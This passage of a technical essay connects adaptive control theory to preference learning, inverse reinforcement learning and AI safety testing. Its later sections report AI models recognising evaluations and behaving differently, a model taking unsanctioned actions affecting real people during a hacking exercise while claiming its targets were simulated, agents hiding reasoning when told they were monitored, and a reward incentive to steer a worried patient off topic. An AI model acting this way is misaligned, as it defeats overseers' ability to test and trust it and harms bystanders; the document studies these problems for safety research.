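| 0.817 | 0.087 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 79% |

The controller can easily get stuck on the false model. Suppose the engineer knows that the plant is either the true one or the one in the second row, and the controller always uses whichever model has the smaller sum of squared prediction errors so far. It starts with the true model and an output of 1. The two predictions for the next output differ by only 0.047, so there is a 49 per cent chance that noise makes the false model look better after a single measurement. The controller then switches to a gain of 0.5, where both models predict the same thing, so the false model keeps its lead and the controller never switches back. If the true model is still ahead after the first measurement, a later one can put the false model ahead, and the overall chance of getting stuck is more than 90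 per cent.

Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, studied systems that jump between states with probabilities that depend on the chosen action and on an unknown parameter with finitely many possible values. At each step, the controller finds the most likely value and applies the rule prepared for it. They proved that the estimate converges to a value that gives the right transition probabilities under the rule prepared for that value. It need not be the true value, and Campi and Kumar credit them with the first example in which it isn't. Kumar gave an example for linear plants with quadratic costs in 1983.

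### When a false estimate does no harm

Sometimes the control is optimal even though the estimate is wrong. Suppose the objective penalizes only the output, not the input. The controller then chooses the input that should bring the next output to zero, so its gain is $K = \hat a/\hat b$ and the predicted closed-loop factor is 0. If the plant's actual factor, $a - bK$, is also 0, the gain equals the optimal gain, $a/b$. As with tracking a constant command, only the ratio of the two estimates has to be right.

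Engineers call this minimum variance control. Becker, Kumar and Wei (1985) analysed the geometry of the estimates in such a loop in *Adaptive control with the stochastic approximation algorithm*, which Annaswamy and Fradkov cite for the result that the estimates can converge to false values with positive probability. This would do no harm in the example above. It becomes harmful when the objective also penalises the input, because the best gain then depends on $a$ and $b$ separately.

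*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) gives a precise condition for linear plants with quadratic costs. When a known plant runs under its own optimal gain, some small changes in its parameters may leave the closed loop looking the same. *Controller identifiability* holds if none of these changes alters the optimal gain, at least to first order. Data from the optimal loop then lack some information about the plant, but none that the controller needs.

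*Regret* is a controller's total expected extra cost over $T$ steps, compared with a controller that knows the plant. Liu considers the worst case among plants close to the known one. The best achievable regret grows like $\log T$ if controller identifiability holds and like $\sqrt T$ if it fails. If the gain doesn't depend on the unknown parameters to first order, regret stays bounded. In the example where the cost includes the input, an engineer who knows either $a$ or $b$ can work out the other from $a - bK$, so regret grows like $\log T$. If the engineer knows neither, it grows like $\sqrt T$. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) extends Liu's test to costs that may be zero in some directions.

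### Caution and probing

In 1960 Feldbaum described how an ideal controller would handle missing information. Annaswamy and Fradkov summarise his idea, *dual control*, as a mix of *caution*, which keeps the control safe while the parameters are uncertain, and *probing*, which makes the data more informative.

Suppose that the output is 1 and $a$ is known to be 1, while $b$ has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. A certainty-equivalent controller applies $u = -1$, which would bring the next output to zero if $b$ were exactly 1. Leaving out noise, the expected square of the next output is

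$$(1+u)^2 + u^2 ,$$

where the second term comes from the uncertainty in $b$. At $u = -1$ this equals 1, the same as with no input at all. The cautious choice is $u = -0.5$, which halves it.

But the information that a measurement carries about $b$ is proportional to $u^2$, so the cautious input provides only a quarter as much. Caution alone therefore keeps the estimate of $b$ uncertain for longer, which calls for more caution. Probing makes control worse now so that it can be better later. Finding the best mix of caution and probing requires working out how every possible future measurement would change the estimate, which is rarely feasible. Annaswamy and Fradkov call this mix the grand goal of adaptive control, and link it to exploration and exploitation in machine learning.

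### A bias towards cheaper models

Campi and Kumar found a way to avoid false convergence while keeping certainty equivalence. Their method relies on the fact that any model the estimate settles on has an optimal cost at least as high as the true plant's. Once the estimate settles, the real loop and the predicted loop behave alike, so they have the same cost. That cost is the lowest possible for the estimated model, but a different controller might achieve a lower cost on the true plant. In the table, every false model has a higher optimal cost than the true plant.

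A model that predicts too low a cost can't persist in this way. If the plant behaved as the model predicted, its cost would be below the minimum possible, which is a contradiction. Acting on an optimistic error therefore produces data that reveal it, whereas a pessimistic error can last indefinitely.

The remedy is to favour optimistic models slightly. For a plant with state $x$ and unknown matrices $A$ and $B$, the estimator chooses the pair that minimises

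$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\left\|x_s - A x_{s-1} - B u_{s-1}\right\|^2 + \mu_t\,J(A,B),$$

where $J(A,B)$ is the lowest average cost achievable if the model is right. The weight $\mu_t$ must grow without limit, but more slowly than $\log t$. In the example with two candidate models, the false model's lead is frozen, while the penalty on its higher cost keeps growing and eventually outweighs it.

Kumar and Becker introduced this idea in 1982 for Markov chains with finitely many candidate parameters. Campi and Kumar extended it to linear plants whose parameters can lie anywhere in a known bounded set. They proved that the long-run average cost equals the optimum with probability 1, for almost every plant in that set. The proof requires Gaussian noise and exact measurements of the whole state.

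The theorem does not specify how long this takes. With $\mu_t = \sqrt{\log t}$, the penalty overcomes a lead of 0.1 in the two-model example after about 70 steps, but a lead of 0.5 would take about $10^{46}$ steps. Campi and Kumar suspect that the limit on $\mu_t$ is stricter than necessary, since they need it mainly to prove stability.

### Why simple noise is enough for linear plants

Later work measured how much performance is lost to learning over a finite time and found that a simple test signal does almost as well as anything else. The cost curve is flat near the best gain, so a small error in the gain raises the cost in proportion to the square of the error. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves a bound of this kind for certainty-equivalent control if the estimation error is small enough, even when the controller has only noisy measurements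 of the state.

This leads to a short calculation. Suppose the controller adds random noise of variance $s^2$ to its input for $T$ steps. Leaving out constants, the noise itself costs $Ts^2$. It also reduces the squared estimation error to about $1/(Ts^2)$, and acting on an estimate with that error for $T$ steps costs about $1/s^2$. The sum

$$T s^2 + \frac{1}{s^2}$$

is smallest at $s^2 = 1/\sqrt T$, where it equals $2\sqrt T$. Over a million steps, this comes to about 2,000 units of extra cost, compared with roughly 1.6 million for the ideal controller in the example above.

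According to Liu's survey of this work, certainty equivalence with suitable exploration achieves regret of order $\sqrt T$, and no method can improve on this rate if both matrices are unknown. Methods that act on the most optimistic plausible model achieve the same rate, up to logarithmic factors. So for these plants, a controller can achieve the best growth rate of regret without Feldbaum's full calculation or a deliberate bias.

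Noise works well here because a linear plant has few parameters and responds to any input, however small, so every nudge gives some information about $b$. But a language model chooses among an enormous number of separate answers, and judging one may give no information about another.

### Sampling from the current policy

In the online preference learning discussed here, people judge new answers in every round. The simplest method is online DPO, which repeats DPO each round on all the comparisons so far. The current policy writes both answers in each new pair. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) call this *passive exploration* in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, because the answers vary only through the policy's own randomness.

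They prove that it can fail even with one prompt and two possible answers. For any KL coefficient $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a reference model for which, with a probability that doesn't shrink as $\beta$ does, every policy remains at least 1/8 below the optimum for up to

$$T = \tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. That is about 6 rounds at $\beta = 0.05$, 260 at $\beta = 0.02$ and 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$.

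For example, let $\beta = 0.01$, and suppose that the good answer has a reward of 1, the bad one has a reward of 0, and the reference model writes the good answer once in 268,000 attempts. A policy that always gave the good answer would incur a KL penalty of only 0.125, so it would clearly be worth learning. But as long as both answers in every pair are bad, the comparisons contain no information that could change the policy. After 134,000 rounds at the original probabilities, there is still a 37 per cent chance that the good answer has not appeared.

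This resembles the self-confirming models in adaptive control. A reward model that underrates the good answer leads to a policy that avoids it, so the policy's answers provide no evidence against the reward model. But the false model with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.6$ can last forever, whereas a policy that gives every answer some probability will eventually write the good one. The result of Xie and colleagues is that this can take an extremely long time.

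### An optimistic bonus

Their method, XPO, adds *deliberate exploration* to online DPO. The reference model writes one answer in each pair and the current policy writes the other. Training minimises the usual DPO loss plus

$$\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \pi(\tilde y_i),$$

where the $\tilde y_i$ are the reference model's answers and $\alpha$ is a small positive number. The extra term pushes probability away from what the reference model usually writes. In the example with two answers, the only other option is the good answer, so the policy soon tries it. If that answer were worse, people would reject it and the DPO loss would push its probability down again.

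The term is optimistic in a more exact sense too. For the best policy under a reward $r$, the implied reward satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = r(y) - V(r),$$

where $V(r)$ is the highest value that any policy can achieve under $r$ after paying the KL penalty. Lowering $\log\pi$ on the reference model's answers therefore favours rewards with a higher $V(r)$. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, write the common idea behind XPO and two similar methods as choosing the reward that minimises

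$$\ell(r;\mathcal D_t) - \alpha\,V(r),$$

where $\ell$ measures how badly $r$ fits the comparisons $\mathcal D_t$.

Campi and Kumar's criterion has the same form, with optimal cost in place of optimal value and the sign reversed. Both add a measure of fit to a term that favours models under which the best policy would do well. The reason is also the same. A system that is too pessimistic about an action tends to avoid it and so misses the data that would correct the error, whereas a system that is too optimistic tries the action and gets that data.

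Campi and Kumar's weight must grow more slowly than $\log t$. XPO fixes $\alpha$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ for a run of $T$ rounds, but the bonus adds up over rounds, so its total weight on $V(r)$ grows to order $\sqrt T$. Campi and Kumar prove that the long-run average cost is optimal, while Xie and colleagues bound the number of rounds needed to get within a given distance of the optimum.

I would count this as a rediscovery in the sense that the failure, condition and remedy match, but only as a shared mechanism, because neither proof covers the other case. Xie and colleagues took the principle from reinforcement learning theory, where it was already standard. A policy could also miss a good answer in the same way if the reward came from a program instead of human preferences.

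XPO's guarantee depends on *coverability* rather than on a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. Coverability measures how well the best possible sampling distribution would cover every policy that training could produce. With two possible answers it is at most 2, however rarely the reference model writes one of them. In general, its upper limit is the number of possible answers, which is enormous even for short summaries. The guarantee also assumes that the model can represent the best policy and that training finds the exact minimum of a non-convex loss. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other DPO variants while using much less preference data.

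### Which answers should people compare?

XPO's bound also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Chen and colleagues trace this to comparisons between very unequal answers. If a decent answer scores 6 points above the reference model's answer, people prefer it 99.75 per cent of the time. If an excellent answer scores 8 points above the reference model's, they prefer it 99.97 per cent of the time. Telling these rates apart takes thousands of comparisons. But if people compare the two answers directly, they choose the excellent one 88 per cent of the time.

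Xie and colleagues had warned that letting the current policy write both answers can also stop exploration. Chen and colleagues therefore fix the policy that writes the second answer for a while, then replace it with the latest one. They also base the bonus on how often people would prefer the new answers, rather than on the answers' reward. With these changes, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the reward range. An engineer choosing a test signal has a similar problem, because an input that drives a sensor to its limit reveals little about the plant.

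### When passive exploration works

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about online DPO without any bonus. In their version, each round collects a batch of comparisons from the current policy. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the best one and more often produces the answers the best policy would give. This makes the next batch more informative, which brings the policy closer still. They call this the *coverage improvement principle*.

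In their analysis, $C$ is a coverage coefficient for the worst policy within the initial distance $R$ of the target. A batch must contain at least about $C$ comparisons. Once it does, the distance shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches the limit set by sampling noise. To get within a distance $\epsilon$ of the target, online DPO needs about

$$\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\epsilon}\right)$$

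comparisons in total, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. In the worst case, a method that only uses the original policy's answers needs at least about $C/\epsilon^2$. With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is 250,000 comparisons against 100 million. The result offers an explanation for why fresh judgements helped so much in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues.

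It doesn't contradict the result of Xie and colleagues, because the batch-size condition assumes away the difficulty they describe. In the worst case $C$ is exponential in $R$, and Kim and colleagues mostly take $R$ to be about $1/\beta$, so a sufficient first batch can be exponentially large in $1/\beta$. Kim and colleagues accept that a learner that starts by sampling from the original model can't avoid this. Their result describes how fast learning proceeds after the wait for the first useful comparisons that Xie and colleagues describe.

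Their other assumptions help too. They assume that the reward is linear in a known list of features, so a judgement of one answer provides information about answers with similar features. They also assume that the best policy varies its answers along every feature direction, which keeps the data informative as the learned policy approaches it. In the example with $\beta = 0.01$, the best policy gives the good answer almost every time, so this second assumption barely holds.

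In practice, passive exploration depends on how often the starting model already writes something close to the best answer. If it does so once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 10,000 pairs contains about 20 examples to learn from, but at once in a billion, the batch will almost certainly contain none. The delay also depends on $\beta$. Kim and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range, and within that range the delay in the two-answer problem goes from negligible to more than 100,000 rounds.

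Kim and colleagues also propose a method that avoids the extra comparisons needed at the start. Half of the samples come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen in advance so that the comparisons measure every feature direction well. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on $C$. The fixed distribution serves the same purpose as an external test signal in closed-loop identification. But computing it requires a known list of features and a way to search all possible answers, and developers of large language models have neither.

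## Can observed behaviour reveal what people or AI systems want?

Observed behaviour narrows down what a person or an AI system wants, but it can't settle the question alone, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. Some differences between those goals never matter, and others matter only after circumstances change. AI systems are harder to judge because they may behave differently when they detect a test than they do in ordinary use.

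An unknown quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. Suppose someone can weigh two suitcases only together, on a scale with a random error of about 1 kilogram. Averaging a hundred weighings gives the total weight to within about 0.1 kilograms, and more weighings reduce the error further. But finding the weight of each suitcase requires a different measurement, because suitcases of 12 and 18 kilograms produce the same readings as suitcases of 10 and 20, however many times they are weighed together.

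### Which costs make a controller optimal?

Engineers normally choose a cost function and calculate the controller that minimises it. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked the reverse question of which cost functions a given controller minimises, a problem now known as *inverse optimal control*. He answered it for quadratic cost functions and linear plants with constant coefficients, a single input and a measurable state.

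Take the plant $dx/dt = x + u$ and the controller $u = -3x$. This controller is optimal for both of these costs:

$$J_A = \int_0^\infty \left(3x^2 + u^2\right)dt, \qquad J_B = \int_0^\infty \left(5x^2 + 2xu + u^2\right)dt .$$

The second integrand exceeds the first by $2x(x+u)$. Since $x + u$ is $dx/dt$, this difference is the time derivative of $x^2$, and it integrates to $-x(0)^2$ for any controller that brings the state to zero. $J_B$ is therefore lower than $J_A$ by $x(0)^2$, which depends only on the plant's starting state. The two costs rank all such controllers identically, so nobody can tell from even a perfect recording of the loop which cost the designer meant to minimize.

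Some controllers are not optimal for any cost of the simpler form $qx^2 + u^2$ with $q \ge 0$. On this plant, such costs always lead to a gain of at least 2, although a gain of 1.5 also stabilises the plant. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) proved that if the cost can also include a cross term such as $2xu$, every linear system whose input depends only on its current state is optimal for some quadratic cost. Assuming optimality therefore does not rule out any controller of this kind. For example, the gain of 1.5 is optimal for the cost $(u + 1.5x)^2$, which is zero whenever $u = -1.5x$.

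### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ng and Russell took up the same problem for reinforcement learning in 2000. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour, assuming the agent acts optimally. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh note that infinitely many rewards may fit any behaviour in a fixed environment. A constant reward fits all behaviour, since it makes every action equally good. Much of the early work therefore relied on rules of thumb to choose among rewards.

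Ng, Harada and Russell had described an important source of this ambiguity in 1999. In *potential-based shaping*, a designer picks any function $\Phi$ of the state and adds a term to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole run the added terms cancel, apart from $-\Phi$ at the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. The two costs above differ in just this way, with $x^2$ as the potential and no discounting. Inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning share this theorem.

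Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described every reward compatible with a given policy. They assumed an agent that favours better actions but keeps some randomness, which *entropy regularisation* produces by rewarding varied behaviour. If $\lambda$ is the strength of that preference for variety, the compatible rewards are

$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[v(s')\,|\,s,a\right],$$

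where $v$ can be any function of the state. The data leave one free number per state. Econometricians who infer people's preferences from their choices already had a version of this result, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) as well as to Cao and colleagues. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, and adds that behaviour also leaves open the rewards in situations that the agent never reaches. This second gap is a lack of coverage.

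### What a second environment adds

Shaping does no harm if the developer only wants to reproduce the behaviour in the same environment, but it can in a different one. If the plant changes to $dx/dt = -x + u$, the optimal gain is 1 under the cost function $J_A$ and 1.83 under $J_B$. If the designer had meant $J_A$ but an engineer inferred $J_B$, the engineer's controller would give a value of $J_A$ 12 per cent above the minimum, even though it matched the designer's perfectly on the old plant.

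Observing the designer's controllers on both plants removes the ambiguity. Write the unknown cost as $qx^2 + 2sxu + u^2$. The gain of 3 on the old plant implies $q - 2s = 3$, and the gain of 1 on the new plant implies $q + 2s = 3$. The only solution is $q = 3$ and $s = 0$, which gives $J_A$. Only the overall scale remains unknown, because doubling a cost does not change which controller minimises it.

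Cao and colleagues proved a general version for entropy-regularised agents. Behaviour under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. Two different discount factors can have the same effect, because a shaping term that cancels under one value of $\gamma$ generally doesn't cancel under another. Rolland and colleagues found the exact condition for two environments in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Each environment has its own unknown $v$, with one value for each of the $n$ states, so there are $2n$ unknowns. The shared reward links them through one linear equation for each state and action. These equations must have rank $2n - 1$, which leaves only the constant undetermined. Amin and Singh showed that an experimenter who can choose the environments freely needs only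 a few.

The extra environments serve the same purpose as a varied input in system identification, and an environment too similar to the first adds as little information as a second constant input. The theorems also assume that the researcher knows how the agent discounts future rewards and randomises its actions, and that the reward is the same in every environment, although people may well want different things in different settings.

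Recent work often accepts that many rewards fit the same behaviour and tries to recover less than the exact reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares to pick one of the compatible rewards, so that an estimator has a definite target. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that makes a player respond to an opponent in approximately the same way as the true reward would. But data from a single fixed pair of policies can be insufficient even for this. Recovering the exact reward is harder, because players seldom choose some actions and the error bound can grow exponentially as a result. A reward can therefore be identifiable in theory even when it is impossible to collect enough data to find it.

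### People who make mistakes

People don't always act in their own interest, and a record of their behaviour doesn't show which choices were mistakes. Suppose a person chooses tea over coffee with probability $\sigma(\kappa\,\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is how much more they like tea and $\kappa$ is how reliably they act on their preferences. If they choose tea 73 per cent of the time, then $\kappa\Delta = 1$. They may like tea slightly more and choose reliably, or like it much more and choose less reliably. It is also mathematically possible that they prefer coffee but systematically pick what they like less, with $\kappa$ and $\Delta$ both negative.

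Armstrong and Mindermann generalised this argument in 2018. They treated behaviour as the product of a reward and a *planner*, the procedure that turns a reward into actions. A perfect planner can explain any behaviour if the reward favours exactly that behaviour. So can a planner that always does the worst thing, combined with the opposite reward, or one that ignores rewards. Nobody believes the last two about people, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such explanations are about as simple as any that fit, so a preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude them.

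Observing the agent in a second environment doesn't help either, because an agent that minimises $-r$ acts like one that maximises $r$ in every environment. Researchers have to make assumptions about people, for example that someone who complains about an outcome probably didn't want it. These assumptions may be reasonable, but behaviour alone can't confirm them.

### What comparisons leave open

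The usual preference formula in RLHF, known as the *Bradley–Terry model*, depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding any amount $c(x)$ to the score of every answer to prompt $x$ therefore leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Enough comparisons can determine the score differences between answers to the same prompt, but not $c(x)$. This is the one-step case of the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. The prompt is the state $s$, and since nothing follows the answer, the free term $v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$ reduces to $v(s)$.

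This ambiguity does not affect ordinary policy training. In the formula for the optimal policy, $\pi \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt multiplies all their weights by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised. GRPO also removes the constant, because it subtracts the group's average reward.

The constant does matter when developers compare scores across prompts. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a medical question 2 and 1, and two answers to a cooking question 6 and 5. Scores of 12 and 11 for the medical answers would fit people's comparisons equally well. A developer who discards every answer that scores below 4 would lose both medical answers because of a constant that isn't based on anyone's judgement. Clipping the scores at 5 would give both cooking answers the same score, although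 people preferred one of them.

The constant is harmless when the model cannot influence its prompts, but it matters in conversations, where each answer affects the next prompt. With the scores above, a model rewarded for each turn could gain about 4 points by steering a worried patient towards cooking. Asking people to compare whole conversations that begin with the same prompt would remove this incentive.

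The comparisons can also conceal disagreement. If people prefer one answer 60 per cent of the time, everyone may have the same mild preference, or 60 per cent of people may always choose it while 40 per cent always choose the other. One judgement from each anonymous rater can't distinguish these cases, but asking the same raters repeatedly would. The distinction matters a great deal to a developer who could offer the two groups different answers, though it may make little difference for a single policy that serves everyone.

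A reward model may also credit the wrong feature of an answer. If good answers in the data are always longer, a preference for length explains the comparisons as well as a preference for quality does. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives conditions under which data from several environments separate the features that determine the reward from the irrelevant ones. The main condition is that the environments differ only in the irrelevant features. Even then, the theorem recovers the relevant features only up to an invertible transformation, which preserves their information but not their scale or meaning. Developers also have to know in advance that people will judge answers to a new set of prompts by the same standards.

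### Behavioural tests as identification experiments

Safety tests of AI models are identification experiments as well. Evaluators choose the inputs, record the model's behaviour and predict from it what the model will do in ordinary use. Suppose one model always follows its instructions and another follows them only when it recognises a test. If the second model recognises every test, the two produce identical records, and evaluators can't tell them apart by running more tests of the same kind.

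Tests become less informative even if a model recognises only some of them. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in one of every 1,000 relevant situations, but never when it suspects it is being tested. If it never suspected this, evaluators would need 3,000 test runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the action at least once. If it suspected this in 96 per cent of runs, they would need 75,000. The tests measure only how often the model acts harmfully during them, so evaluators can fail to distinguish a safe model from one that is good at detecting tests.

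The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the figure is the share of runs in one pre-deployment test. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report accompanying AISI's publication, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

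The 96 per cent figure comes from one test of one pre-release version, and a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. The figure also doesn't measure how often the model has the same thought in ordinary use. If that rate were also 96 per cent, the model would not be distinguishing tests from everyday tasks. For identification, it is more useful to know the difference between the two rates and how the thought affects behaviour.

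cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates these questions. *Evaluation awareness* is the ability to recognise a test, while *evaluation invariance* means behaving the same whether or not the model believes it is in one. Anthropic's reviewers used internal readouts to score Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates which way the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. A model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test and one that becomes more reckless because it thinks nothing is real could have the same score.

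Both possibilities have come up in practice. In July 2026 AISI gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network with the internet connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

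XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Better training may have made the models safer, or the models may have been more aware of being evaluated. Good behaviour in the test fits both explanations, so repeating the test can't resolve the disagreement. Bad behaviour is more informative. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat it as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

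### A plant that recognises the experiment

Classical system identification has no ready counterpart to this problem. When the engineers near San Diego asked the driver to pulse the throttle, the truck responded to the force, whatever the reason for the pulse. The theory assumes that one set of parameters generates both the experimental data and the later behaviour. A plant can behave differently outside the tested range, as Anderson's example with the extra lag shows, but an engineer can extend the range and measure the new behaviour. An evaluator can't test how a model behaves when it isn't being tested, so the best available substitute is a test that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use.

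Volkswagen's diesel cars came close to being such a plant. In 2015 US regulators announced that the cars' software detected emissions tests and fully enabled the emission controls only during them. Measurements on the open road had revealed the higher emissions. Volkswagen's engineers had written the detector deliberately, and investigators could look for it in the software. But a language model can recognise a test without anyone having written a detector into it.

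The road measurements suggest studying ordinary use as one remedy. Åström and Bohlin identified plants from normal operating records in 1965, and AI developers now do something similar. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. Such records avoid the artificial setting, but they bring back the problem of excitation. A model may complete a million routine tasks without ever having a chance to resist a shutdown, in which case the records contain nothing about what it would do. Tests are also most conspicuous in situations like that. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that this earlier model suspected a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts overall, but more often in scenarios such as shutdown.

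Evaluators can also vary whether a model believes it is being watched. 凤凰网 reports that when OpenAI told agents a monitor was watching, they wrote down markedly less of their reasoning. This directly measures how the agents respond to observation. The opposite message is harder to use, because a model has little reason to believe an evaluator who says nobody is watching.

### Do internal activations settle the question?

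A network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, can distinguish models that behave alike. A model that is always careful must differ internally from one that is careful only in tests. Activations therefore act as extra sensors, which in control engineering can reveal a state that the output doesn't show.

Anthropic located directions in Mythos Preview's activations associated with awareness of tests and monitoring, and suppressed them. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the model's system card, the model then cooperated more with human misuse and harmful instructions, while its rates of deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with suppression, its overall misalignment stayed below that of two earlier models tested without it. This is the nearest thing to an experiment on an unsuspecting model, and it suggests that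 awareness had been restraining some bad behaviour. But the suppressed directions may also promote caution in general, in which case removing them would increase cooperation with misuse even in a model that never treats tests differently.

Choosing between such explanations requires knowing what a direction represents. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to work this out by finding human-readable algorithms inside networks. Even a complete record of activations may fit several algorithms. Suppose a layer stores two inputs $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and their product $ab$. The network then outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1:

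$$a + b - 2ab .$$

One researcher might say that the network computes "at least one" as $a + b - ab$ and subtracts "both", which is $ab$. Another might say that it computes "only $a$" as $a - ab$ and "only $b$" as $b - ab$, then adds them. All four quantities are present in the layer. If either researcher changes one of their own two quantities and holds the other constant, the output changes exactly as their algorithm predicts. Neither observation nor this kind of intervention favours one account over the other.

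Control engineers face a related ambiguity, because they can write a linear model's internal state in any coordinates without changing how the output responds to the input. Their choice of coordinates is only a convention, but interpretability researchers want to know which quantities the network actually uses.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) formally studies whether explanations of how a network works are unique. Some researchers begin by finding a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, and then interpret it. Others begin with a candidate algorithm and search the activations for a place where the network might implement it. The experiments tested both approaches on Boolean functions, using networks small enough to enumerate the candidates. Neither approach gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit had several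 interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network. The results show that complete access to a network doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, but they don't show how common this problem is in large models.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more hopeful. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, and that the fit between an explanation and a network is well defined. They think the field's success depends on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Even so, more than one explanation may fit a network well. The companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), adds criteria for judging explanations, including how well they compress what researchers observe. But the two accounts in the example above are about equally short, so compression gives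 little reason to prefer either.

Oversight may not need a unique explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses a pragmatic standard under which an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or allow people to change it. Liu's controller identifiability sets a similar standard for plants, where missing information does no harm if it wouldn't change the controller. For a safety test, the two accounts of $a + b - 2ab$ are interchangeable because they predict the same output for every input, but the two accounts of Mythos Preview are not interchangeable. If the suppressed directions carry only awareness of tests, the model will be more willing to help with misuse when it doesn't suspect a test. If they carry general caution, it may be no more willing than it was in the tests.

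## Which guarantees survive in modern AI systems?

Few of adaptive control's guarantees hold for large neural networks, because the classical proofs rely on facts about the controlled system that nobody knows for a network. Bounds on prediction errors carry over better than guarantees about parameters. Researchers disagree about whether feedback could keep a rapidly changing AI system aligned without such proofs.

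### What the proofs assume

Annaswamy and Fradkov list what an engineer has to know about a linear plant before the standard discrete-time proof applies, including the plant's order (how many past outputs affect the next one), the delay before an input takes effect, and the sign of the plant's gain. The plant must also have stable zeros, a condition explained below. In return, the guarantee holds from any starting point while the plant is running, and the controller needs no training beforehand.

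| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | Large neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters enter linearly | The unknown terms then cancel in the Lyapunov function | True only of the last layer, while the others stay fixed |
| Known order and delay | They determine the form of the controller | No agreed order, and harm from an update may take weeks to appear |
| Known sign of the gain | A correction with the wrong sign increases the error | Known for the training loss, unknown for what people want |
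| Stable zeros | Without them, the input can grow without limit while the output looks perfect | No accepted counterpart |
| Measurable error against a known target | The adaptive law multiplies by this error | Available if a program can check the answers, missing for human preferences |

To see why zeros matter, suppose a plant's next output is $y_{k+1} = u_k - 2u_{k-1}$ and the controller has to hold it at 1. The controller must choose $u_k = 1 + 2u_{k-1}$, which gives inputs of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. The output is right at every step, but the input has passed a million by the twentieth. Training that holds one measured score steady could similarly push up something nobody measures.

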